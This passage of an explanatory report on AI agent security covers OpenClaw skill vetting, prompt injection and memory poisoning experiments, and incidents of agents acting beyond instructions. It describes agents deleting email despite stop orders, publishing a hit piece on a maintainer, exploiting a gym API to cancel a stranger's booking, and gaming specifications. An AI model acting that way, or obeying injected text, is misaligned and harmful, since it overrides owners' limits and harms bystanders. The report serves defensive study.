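Agreement between scanners would not prove them right anyway, so Xiong and Zhang compared them with people. Two annotators independently judged 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged 69 as needing human review. Weighted to the pool from which the sample came, the results were:

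| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of other skills that it correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% |

Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the annotators would still have sent 24% for review. These rates come from a pool of only 276 skills, the ones whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. The annotators flagged concerns such as privacy or financial risk as well as malware, so VirusTotal's 25% is not its success rate against viruses.

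Scanners can also raise false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. They then took a sample of 2,887 flagged skills from several sources and compared each with the GitHub project it belonged to. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This is good evidence that many warnings are false, but weaker evidence that few skills are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, and the check covered at most 100 lines from each of three project files. The malicious line in the Polymarket tool was around line 180. An attacker could also write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

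ClawHub can't solve this by blocking everything a scanner flags. If a scanner wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills, it would raise about 3,400 false alarms in a marketplace the size of ClawHub in May, or 16 for every skill ClawScan rated malicious. Someone would have to sort through them, and few users help. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment.

### Skills that change after approval

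A correct verdict on a skill can also become outdated. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration from June in which a security company published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. The skill passed every check. The company then changed the page at that address, so agents received new instructions even though the skill had not changed.

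Legitimate skills can also fetch new instructions after installation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's official skill told agents to check regularly for new versions of their instructions, which would have let the site's operator redirect all of them at once. Tencent found a skill with a similar mechanism that had passed ClawHub's tests. It appeared to be a data recovery tool, but it could download and run whatever its author's server sent. The server no longer responded, so Tencent built a substitute to show how the attack would work.

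In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had also cloned existing skills and later inserted code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims.

The problem extends beyond OpenClaw. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn describes a campaign that has imitated popular skills for programming agents since July. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains that the fakes contain the text editor Notepad++'s genuine, signed updater, which loads the attacker's file from the same folder. On 26 November, the security company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still carried the malicious files. Most of these repositories were copies of others.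 One fake was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

### Old problems and new ones

Much of this also happens on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and in browser extension stores. Koi had already tracked attackers who found a growing marketplace with loose rules, copied popular names and targeted users who had something worth stealing. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 voice skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found weak vetting, publishers using arbitrary developer names and skills being changed after approval.

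Older marketplaces also offer some tested remedies. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend fixed copies of each skill, stronger checks on publishers and a ban on reusing abandoned names. They found 121 skills on two marketplaces other than ClawHub that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects, whose names a stranger could have claimed. ClawHub avoids this problem because it hosts the files itself. But when Koc and colleagues described its system, it had not yet introduced signatures that would let users verify a skill's origin.

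An npm package can usually run an installation script with the user's own permissions and steal many of the same files as a malicious skill. Unit 42 argues that skills are more dangerous because runtimes and containers often restrict ordinary malware, but this overstates the difference. A skill also reaches an agent that interprets ordinary language and is already logged in to the owner's accounts. Of the 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed, 91% combined malicious code with text meant to manipulate the agent, which might then accept something a person would refuse.

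Two of the skills that Unit 42 found did not need to install malware. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and to use referral links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and the advice would look impartial to the agent's owner.

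The other skill had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token first at the lowest price, then sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

A virus scanner can find little wrong with either skill, because fetching prices and making payments are normal jobs for an agent. The fraud is that the instructions serve someone other than the user. A reviewer can catch this only by comparing a skill's advertised purpose with what it makes the agent do, which may depend on a server that the publisher controls.

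Vetting can make skills much safer, as it seems to have done with ClawHavoc's crude lures, but it is unlikely to make them safe enough to run with an agent's full authority. The rest of the protection has to come from limits on the agent, such as a sandbox, a short list of sites it can contact and a separate approval for payments. These would limit how much one bad skill could steal, though they would not stop every bad recommendation.

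### Measuring whether vetting works

A better test would take a random sample of skills every month and apply the same definition of "malicious" each time. Researchers would run each skill in a sandbox with fake credentials, record what it tried to send out, and run it again some weeks later to catch changes. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about three, so the test would need several thousand skills to detect a trend. ClawHub would also have to publish reliable installation figures, because the harm a malicious skill does depends partly on how many people use it.

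Koc and colleagues propose having people label a set of skills, weighted toward cases where the scanners disagree. The labels would help calibrate the scanners, but using them to estimate the share of malicious skills in the marketplace would require a statistical correction. Outsiders currently have trouble repeating this kind of work. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped showing users' comments.

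ClawHub could also let outside testers submit harmless imitations of known attacks, including skills that change after approval. It could then publish how many get through and how long they stay up. If only the skills that change after approval still got through, more scanning before publication would add little, and the effort would be better spent on limiting what installed skills can do.

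## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. Nobody has to install anything, as they would with a malicious skill. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, points out that attackers don't need to choose a victim, because they can send one email to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it.

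Newer models resist these attacks much better than older ones. It is unclear whether models will eventually stop being vulnerable, or whether owners will always have to limit what an agent can do after it has read something from a stranger.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases. In that attack, someone types a database command into a web form, such as in the surname box, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send its own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database treats anything typed in the box as a surname.

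A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. Labels mark where each part begins, but the labels are tokens too. Training makes a model give more weight to text labelled as the owner's, but this is a tendency learned from examples, and no ordinary code enforces it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes attacks in which outside text imitates the labels, so that part of a web page looks like a message from the user.

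Owners often want an agent to follow some of the instructions in outside text, so developers can't simply train models to ignore them all. If an owner tells the agent to sort out whatever Dana needs, the instructions are in Dana's email. The model has to judge which requests fit the owner's wishes, and an attacker can try to write one that seems to fit.

### From an email to an action

Suppose an owner asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message contains a hidden request for a private file. OpenClaw runs the email tool and adds the messages to the context. If the injection works, the model then outputs a tool call to open the file instead of a summary. The call has the same format as a legitimate one and doesn't record whose words led to it, so OpenClaw runs it. The file's contents enter the context, and another call sends them out. The agent may then write a good summary, leaving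 the owner with no reason to suspect anything.

Ying and colleagues emphasise that each step of an attack can look harmless. Owners often ask agents to read, compress and upload files, so a filter that checks one call at a time may allow all three. To catch the attack, the filter would have to compare the whole sequence with what the owner asked for.

### How memory carries an injection forward

An injection normally loses its effect when the session ends, but OpenClaw's memory files last longer. If an attacker gets the agent to save a false note, the note can still influence the agent weeks later, even after the owner has deleted the email that contained the injection.

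Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested this on a live OpenClaw agent with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They planted false information in one session and made a related request in another. In one case, they planted a note that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When they later asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking, although it had asked for confirmation when there was no such note.

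False entries in the long-term memory file led to the harmful action in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. False information placed only in the current conversation did so in 40% to 83%. The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of the four models, at 80% versus 40%. Models seem to treat a saved note as more reliable than information from a few messages ago, a reasonable default that becomes dangerous if a stranger wrote the note.

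Some false notes are easier to catch than others. An agent could check an invented history of refunds against Stripe's records, but it has no such record to check a false address for the owner's backups, because where the backups go is the owner's preference.

The team also tried telling the agent to propose any lasting change to its memory and wait for approval. This reduced the share of false entries that got in from 87% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate updates that got in from 100% to 13% or less. The test counted an update only if the agent wrote it, even though the agent had been told to wait. An owner could have approved the legitimate updates, but would have had to read another prompt. Wang, Tu and colleagues' conclusion that the protection effectively stops the agent from learning therefore seems too pessimistic.

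### Comparing models on OpenClaw

The same experiment is the best available comparison of models within OpenClaw. It covered 12 kinds of harm, from emailing out a passport scan to permanently deleting messages. The researchers tested four models on 88 cases each, 76 with a planted attack and 12 without, and averaged the results over five runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

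| What the researchers planted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| False memory or conversation | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% |
| False profile or rules | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% |
| Malicious skill | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% |

Wang, Tu and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture, because planted information made every model much less safe. But the choice of model also made a large difference. Attacks using false memories and conversations succeeded half as often on Opus 4.6 as on Sonnet 4.5.

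A better model helped against attacks in a skill's written instructions, which succeeded 75% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and only 3.3% with Opus 4.6. Attacks in a skill's script succeeded every time with both. Most of the models ran scripts without reading them, so their ability to recognise suspicious text made no difference. GPT-5.4 sometimes opened a script first and refused to run it, which lowered the attacks' success rate to 77%.

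These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary email. The researchers planted false memories by sending the agent direct messages, and an agent is supposed to remember what its owner tells it. The experiment is better evidence of what happens after an injection succeeds than of how often a stranger's email would succeed.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 205 tests on OpenClaw and five products derived from it. Most of the tests were direct requests for harmful actions, so they measure how far an agent helps an attacker who can already message it. In the tests of whether OpenClaw would send data out, it never did so with GPT-5.4 mini, but did in 20% of them with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

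The researchers also ran Kimi K2.5 in a different framework, KimiClaw, where it carried out 67% of the requests to spread to other computers, compared with 8% in OpenClaw. But it carried out none of the requests to send data out, compared with 20% in OpenClaw. Each category seems to contain only about a dozen tests, but differences this large suggest that the framework can matter as much as the model.

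A third evaluation, *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared different defences on the same model, GLM-5. It used 140 attacks, 20 of them prompt injections. Three existing security tools stopped 45%, 55% and 65% of the injections, while the team's own system, also called ClawKeeper, stopped 90%. The system adds safety rules to the agent's context, checks the agent's behaviour with a plug-in, and runs a second OpenClaw agent that watches the first and can pause it until the owner confirms an action.

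ClawKeeper looks promising, but it was tested on only 20 attacks. Stopping 18 of them, or 90%, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from just under 70% to almost 99%. The system's developers also wrote the tests. They give no result for OpenClaw without any added tool, so it is unclear how many of the attacks GLM-5 would have resisted by itself.

### What the laboratories report

Detailed figures on prompt injection come mostly from Anthropic. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared three AI developers and found that only Anthropic published how the success rate of injections rises with the number of attempts.

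Anthropic's models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

Gray Swan has since built a new benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public contests in which people tried to hijack agents. It chose attacks that tended to work on more than one model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Gray Swan, several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, describe one such contest. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. By September, the rate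 at which attacks succeeded within ten attempts had fallen from 4.9% for Fable 5 to 0.7% for Fable 5.1.

The first three columns of figures below come from this benchmark. The last two come from a much harsher test of coding agents. Gray Swan trained an attacking program called Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then gave it 200 attempts at each.

| Model | Known attacks, 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts | Trained attacker, per attempt | Trained attacker, with injection filters |
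|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted known attacks best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Many of Fable 5.1's remaining failures happened when it operated a computer through the screen. No attack worked when it used tools directly, which is how an OpenClaw agent usually handles email.

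The trained attacker did far better, succeeding against Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and in 36 even with filters that check tool outputs for injections. Anthropic describes this as a stress test, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's set-up and risks detection with every failure. That's fair, but it applies less to hobbyists. OpenClaw is public, and so are most of the models people run in it, so an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as necessary. The attacker would be missing only the owner's files, skills and settings.

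Fable 5.1's failures in this test all came through an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a separate filter to catch requests related to hacking and pass them to Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones.

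More capable models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. The same attacker succeeded in 19% of its attempts against Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less powerful line of models, and in 91% against Opus 5. Resistance seems to depend heavily on how a company trains a model, and a model that resists injection well can still be less cautious in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

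### Why a low rate may not be enough

If each of n independent attacks succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of installing at least one malicious skill.

At a success rate of 0.2%, one attempt is very unlikely to work, but a thousand attempts have an 86% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate on known attacks is rounded from five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, a thousand attempts have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

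Real attempts are not fully independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula gives a 99% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeds, but The Decoder reports 63%. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attack, so repeated attempts on a resistant one achieve little. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk to a single agent under repeated attack.

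An attacker who sends one email to a thousand agents, with a 0.2% success rate, will succeed against two on average. Whether the attempts succeed independently affects the spread around that average but not the average itself. If all thousand agents run the same model in the same framework, a given email may fail on nearly all of them or work on a large share. Most campaigns would then achieve nothing, but an occasional one could affect a great many owners on the same day.

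### Better models or less authority

People who think training and filters are overcoming prompt injection can point to how quickly models have improved. Well-known attacks that would have worked on most models a year ago now rarely work on the best ones. Filters can also stop attacks that the model misses. They cut the trained attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%. In Claude Code, Anthropic filters both incoming text and outgoing actions, and an attack has to get past both filters. An attacker may also move on to easier targets long before trying a thousand emails.

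However, OpenClaw owners may not get all of this protection. Anthropic describes these filters as part of its own products, so an owner who connects OpenClaw to the same model may be protected only by the model's training. Many owners also choose a cheaper model, so the best benchmark score is a poor guide to the typical hobbyist's risk.

A firm limit on an agent's authority holds however persuasive the text is, so an agent that cannot contact unknown addresses can't send a file to one. Ying and colleagues propose running each tool in a temporary sandbox with restricted network access, though only as a theoretical design. Defences that rely on the model's judgement have had mixed results in tests. The best one that Wang, Tu and colleagues tried was a safety checklist, tested on Sonnet 4.5. It cut the success rate of false memories and conversations from 89% to 18%, but malicious skills still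 succeeded 64% of the time. When the researchers installed the checklist without loading it at the start of each session, false memories and conversations still worked 72% of the time.

Limits have weaknesses too. An agent allowed to email customers can send them something false, and an agent that only writes summaries can leave out an important message. Strict limits will also annoy owners who want an agent to handle unexpected tasks. Even so, the trained attacker's results make it hard to justify relying on a model alone when one mistake could empty an account or publish private records. When the owner can easily undo the damage, as with sorting newsletters into folders, the best current models may already be good enough.

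The two approaches also work well together, because training makes injections succeed less often and limits reduce the damage when one does. Removing one part of the lethal trifecta is one such limit.

### Demonstrations and real victims

None of the experiments above harmed a hobbyist. Wang, Tu and colleagues used their own email accounts and ran Stripe in test mode, and the laboratories' figures come from constructed scenarios. These experiments show that the attacks can work, but not that criminals use them often.

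There is some evidence of real attacks, including manipulative text in ClawHub's malicious skills and cases Intruder reported of attackers persuading agents to reveal keys. But messaging an agent directly requires access that an attacker sending a hostile email doesn't need. In the public record, confirmed cases of a hobbyist losing money or data because an agent followed instructions in a stranger's email or web page are much rarer than demonstrations.

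Criminals may have had little reason to use prompt injection while fake installation instructions and open gateways were easier. Many victims may also never have found out. A hijacked agent uses the owner's accounts, so the theft can look like normal activity, and few hobbyists keep logs that would show which email came before the theft.

Researchers could help measure this by running decoy OpenClaw agents with realistic mailboxes and fake credentials that raise an alarm when somebody tries to use them. After several months, they would know how many injections arrive from real attackers and how many succeed.

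To find out whether newer models are less vulnerable to prompt injection, researchers would need to test several generations of models in the same version of OpenClaw, with identical permissions and with attacks that arrive by email or web page. They would have to train a new attacker against each model, because an attacker trained on older models may make a newer one look safer than it is. They should also test false memories that take effect in a later session, and report results with and without filters.

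Owners could reasonably start to relax their limits if attack success rates kept falling towards zero even when attackers had the same time and money to adapt to each new model. But if the rates fell only for familiar attacks and rose again whenever somebody trained a new attacker, better models would mainly delay successful attacks.

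## Agents that act beyond their instructions

Agents can also do damage through runaway actions, which are consequential actions that the owner did not ask for and no attacker caused. Defences against hostile text don't prevent them, because the agent is working from its owner's words and whatever it comes across during the task.

Most of the public debate about agents acting beyond their instructions concerns four cases from 2026. One agent mass-deleted its owner's email, another published an attack on a volunteer programmer, a third made its owner a dating profile, and a fourth took a stranger off a gym's waiting list. These cases involve different kinds of failure, though people tend to discuss them as a single phenomenon. Losing an instruction is different from guessing at a vague one, and a more capable model might do much less of one and more of the other.

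### The deleted inbox

In late February, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described on X how OpenClaw had suddenly begun deleting large numbers of messages from her inbox (Krebs on Security, 2026). She had told it to "confirm before acting". Her screenshots show the agent carrying on after she ordered it, by instant message, to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, and wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

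Ying and colleagues attribute the deletions to context compression. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, which happens quickly with a full inbox, the framework shortens or discards the older parts. In their account, this removed the owner's restriction, and the agent went on working through the email without it. They give the lost instruction as "Do not delete any emails", which differs from Yue's wording, but either rule should have prevented the deletions if it had still been in the model's context.

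In the posts quoted by Krebs on Security, Yue doesn't identify the model or say how much of the mail she recovered. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so an owner who notices in time can often reverse this kind of damage.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python programming library for drawing charts. The agent was responding to a task that the project had labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of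 having decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. For several days nobody knew who owned the agent, or whether a person had told it to write the post.

The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that Rathbun ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and that the owner switched between several models. The owner called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without help. The Decoder also reports that the owner apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it went up.

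An anonymous owner has an obvious reason to say this, but Shambaugh, who has little reason to be generous, puts the chance that a human was posing as the AI at 5%, according to the technology news site Slashdot. He thinks the agent's "soul" document, a file that describes its character, was "primed for drama", and that the agent then researched, wrote and published the post by itself. He also thinks the owner saw the reaction and was too curious about the experiment to switch the agent off.

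If Shambaugh is right, nobody told the agent to write a post about him, but somebody had given it a personality that made such an attack more likely. The attack would then be partly the result of a human choice and partly the agent's own action, which is a fairly good answer to the sceptics' question about who was really responsible.

The virtual machine was a sensible precaution that protected the owner's files, but it didn't stop the agent from harming Shambaugh, a stranger. The agent needed only a GitHub account and a blog to do that. Most advice to hobbyists concerns what an agent can do to its owner, and much less of it would help protect other people.

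The owner could take the post down but not reverse its effects. After it appeared, Ars Technica published an article on the affair with quotations Shambaugh never gave, then withdrew it. Shambaugh says a reporter had used AI, which made up the quotations. He had been wondering what another agent would make of the accusations if it searched for his name, and the invented quotations gave him an early example.

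### An unrequested dating profile

MoltMatch is a dating site on which agents act for their owners. *We are all becoming lobsters* (Baldo, 2026) describes the case of Jack Luo, a computer science student whose agent created a dating profile for him and started screening possible partners without being explicitly told to.

Baldo uses the case to describe how owners gradually delegate more to their agents. An owner lets an agent write one awkward email, then ten, then all of them, then hands over the calendar and the work chat. No single step looks like a decision to let the agent speak for its owner in everything. Baldo argues that Luo's agent did not malfunction, because it "inferred a goal from context and pursued it", which is what people install agents to do.

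This is a short retelling in a personal essay, and it gives neither the model nor the wording of Luo's request. The wording matters because someone who tells an agent to explore the web and join whatever looks interesting has allowed much more than someone who asks it to tidy a calendar. The case shows that an agent can represent its owner in an intimate matter, but not how far this one strayed from Luo's instructions. Luo could easily delete the profile, but anyone who had read it would already have an impression of him that he had not chosen to give.

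### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, a software developer at an Australian company that sells AI products, wanted places in popular gym classes. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he recounts how his OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got into the booking provider's API, the interface programs use to send it requests. The agent found that it could book classes months before they were supposed to be available.

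Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent responded by cancelling the first person's place as a test, which moved Bird to third, according to Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*. Bird told the agent to undo the change. Its answer began "Bad news" and explained that it could not put the person back, according to *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, from the Australian Computer Society.

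The agent cancelled one reservation and reported it as the result of a test, in the message that Willison (2026) quotes. An agent determined to get Bird into the class would have cancelled three. The cancellation therefore looks more like a careless experiment on a live system than a ruthless pursuit of the goal, but the person at the top of the list still lost their place.

The evidence is decent but incomplete. Bird wrote in the post that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but not that it did. The evidence of the cancellation comes from chat logs and screenshots that Bird gave to ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, which reported the story on 10 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April. Bird has since deleted the post and declined an interview with the BBC, and some readers have wondered whether the incident happened.

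### Aikido's recreation

To test whether the behavior would happen again, the security company Aikido built an imitation gym-booking site with the same two flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026). The web page refused bookings more than seven days ahead, but the server accepted any date. The server also let any member cancel any reservation because it never checked whose reservation it was.

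Aikido ran Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw version 2026.4.1, released on 1 April. The model had its usual safety training but ran without extended thinking, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it acts. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the experiment consisted of ten conversations, with a total of 1,130 messages and tool calls.

| What the agent did | Runs out of 10 | True rates compatible with the result |
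|---|---|---|
| Booked past the seven-day limit after the user's first message | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| Booked past the limit at any point | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| Cancelled another member's reservation | 2 | 3% to 56% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the rates are with so small a sample. Two cancellations in ten conversations could come from an agent that cancels in about one in forty such conversations, or from one that cancels in more than half. The experiment confirms that Opus 4.6 can do what Bird's agent reportedly did, so the story is technically plausible, despite suspicions that it wasn't, but how often the model does this remains very uncertain.

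In one of the two runs, the agent cancelled a confirmed place in a full class, and the site gave it to the next person in the queue. The agent then wrote "I shouldn't have tested that on a real reservation" and "one real member did lose their spot". In both runs, it stopped by itself after the cancellation.

Aikido says that no prompt asked the model to exploit a vulnerability. But all ten opening prompts told it to look at the site's API or backend, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. A user who does both is hinting fairly strongly that the agent should find a way around the limit. Aikido did not test a plain request to book a class for comparison, so the 9 in 10 figure applies to users who talk like developers, which most gym members don't.

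The two flaws also differ in how much they reveal about the model. If a server accepts a booking three weeks ahead, an agent could reasonably assume that the seven-day limit is just a feature of the web page. Cancelling someone else's place is much harder to explain as an innocent mistake.

Aikido also measured the probability of the model's most likely choice at 16 points in the conversations. It averaged 96%, so the model's next step was quite predictable at any given point. A whole conversation is less predictable, because if it contained twenty such choices, the agent would make the most likely choice at every one only about 48% of the time (0.9638²⁰). So an agent can still surprise an owner who has watched it behave well on a task several times.

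None of these results covers a model newer than Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. Anthropic has replaced it several times since, and OpenClaw had released another 168 versions by 25 August. Aikido's researchers expect that Opus 4.6 would refuse more often with extended thinking switched on, but they did not test this. A quick rerun with a newer model would provide little evidence. If the model cancelled strangers' bookings in 20% of conversations, ten runs would still show no cancellations about 11% of the time. Researchers would need about 75 runs of each model to reliably distinguish one that does this 20% of the time from one that does it 5% of the time.

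### Lost instructions

Of the causes behind these cases, a lost instruction is the easiest to repair. A framework can keep the owner's restrictions in a protected part of the context and copy them in again after every compression. Better still, ordinary code can hold back every deletion until the owner approves it, in which case it does not matter what the model has lost. (Whether owners read the approval requests is another question.)

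More capable models should help here, because they can take in more text before they have to discard any, and they write better summaries of what they discard. The counterargument is that owners give better agents longer jobs. A context ten times as large only postpones the problem if the owner then connects a mailbox ten times as large. I still expect the software to improve faster than the jobs grow, because keeping one sentence in context doesn't require much.

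Even when the instruction is kept, the model may not follow it. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had put explicit safety rules into the configuration of Cursor, a commercial programming tool, but its agent still made a disastrous deletion. Shapshak (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breaks the cybersecurity myth*, quotes Crane's complaint that the agent "explained, in writing, exactly which safety rules it ignored". That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to account for a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not the rule affected its actions.

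A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give an agent one restriction and a copy of a large mailbox, then vary the mailbox's size and whether the framework restores the restriction after compression. If violations appear only after compression and disappear when the framework restores the restriction, the fault is in the tooling. Any violations that remain would come from the model.

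### Vague requests

Bird asked whether the agent *could* move him up the list. A person at the gym's front desk would probably have taken this as a question, or as a request to do whatever the rules allowed. The agent tried to move him to find out whether it could. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, published advice on the case a day after the news broke. ASD (2026) lists ambiguous instructions among the conditions that make unsafe actions more likely, and recommends that individuals use agents only for low-risk tasks and have a person review the agents' actions.

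Clearer requests would help, but only up to a point. Hardly anyone asking an agent to book a gym class would think to add that it must not remove other members from the class. Human assistants infer thousands of these conditions from a shared sense of what people do and don't want, and writing them all out would take longer than booking the class.

The optimistic case is that better models are better at filling in unstated conditions. A model with good common sense should predict that Bird would be alarmed to have a stranger removed from the list, as he was. It could also recognise when it is uncertain and check with him.

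Stopping to ask can annoy users, though, and developers have been working to reduce that annoyance. The Hacker News cites an Anthropic test of how often its models wrongly refused harmless but difficult requests. Sonnet 4.5 did so 8.50% of the time, Opus 4.5 0.83% and Opus 4.6 0.04%. People find needless refusals very annoying, so this is real progress. But refusing a request is different from pausing to check it, and a model trained hard to proceed might pause less often when it should. The figures don't show that this happened with Opus 4.6, only that developers are under pressure to make models readier to proceed.

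An agent's competence can also add to the risk. As Baldo points out, owners stop checking an agent's emails because the emails are good. A clumsy agent that misread Luo's wishes would have produced a bad profile or failed to register, but a capable one can turn a wrong guess into finished work that other people respond to before the owner knows about it.

To test this, researchers could give successive models the same underspecified requests, each with one harmless interpretation and one that would affect somebody else. They would record whether the agent asks for clarification, acts on the harmless interpretation or acts on the other one. They would also have to count unnecessary questions on ordinary tasks, since an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score but be impractical to use.

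### Missing checks on the other side

The booking provider is partly to blame for the gym case because its server lacked an ownership check. According to TechRepublic, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes lists of software flaws, ranked this mistake as the biggest risk for APIs in 2023.

The flaw could go unnoticed for years because the website hid it. Members see a button for cancelling their own bookings but not other people's. To get past that, someone had to know how to read the API and think a Pilates class was worth the effort. An agent can work directly with the API and try things out without any effort from its owner, so even a customer with no technical knowledge and no bad intentions can get past a limit that exists only on the web page.

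The bug is an ordinary one, as the young-software view would predict, but it is in the gym's server, which neither OpenClaw's developers nor the agent's owner can patch. Even if the framework improves, its agents will keep encountering badly secured services as long as these exist on the internet.

Bird expects stronger models to find far more of these flaws. He argues that as models get better at programming, they also get better at breaking into systems, because both require tracing how a system works, spotting inconsistencies and testing guesses. He had already watched what he calls a much weaker model find an authorisation flaw by accident. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) argues that billions of agents acting for people would multiply the consequences of every loophole they learn to use.

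The same skills can also help providers fix flaws. Bird's agent drafted a message to the provider that explained the flaw, suggested fixes, and compared the broken functions with others that did check authorisation. It did this only when Bird told it to, but a provider could have set an agent the same task before any customer did. ASD advises companies to scan their own software with AI and other tools. Large companies will presumably do so, but the makers of gym-booking software, the kind of service a personal agent deals with every day, may take longer.

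Security researchers could track this directly by testing a random sample of small booking and shopping services for this flaw each year, with the companies' permission. If the share with the flaw falls quickly, the loopholes are closing faster than agents can find them. If it barely changes, agents' restraint becomes much more important.

### Carrying on despite the signs

In Aikido's tests, the model had information showing that the reservation belonged to another member, and immediately after cancelling it, the model accurately explained why this was wrong. Bird's agent likewise described the missing authorisation check in the same message that reported exploiting it. ASD calls the general pattern specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

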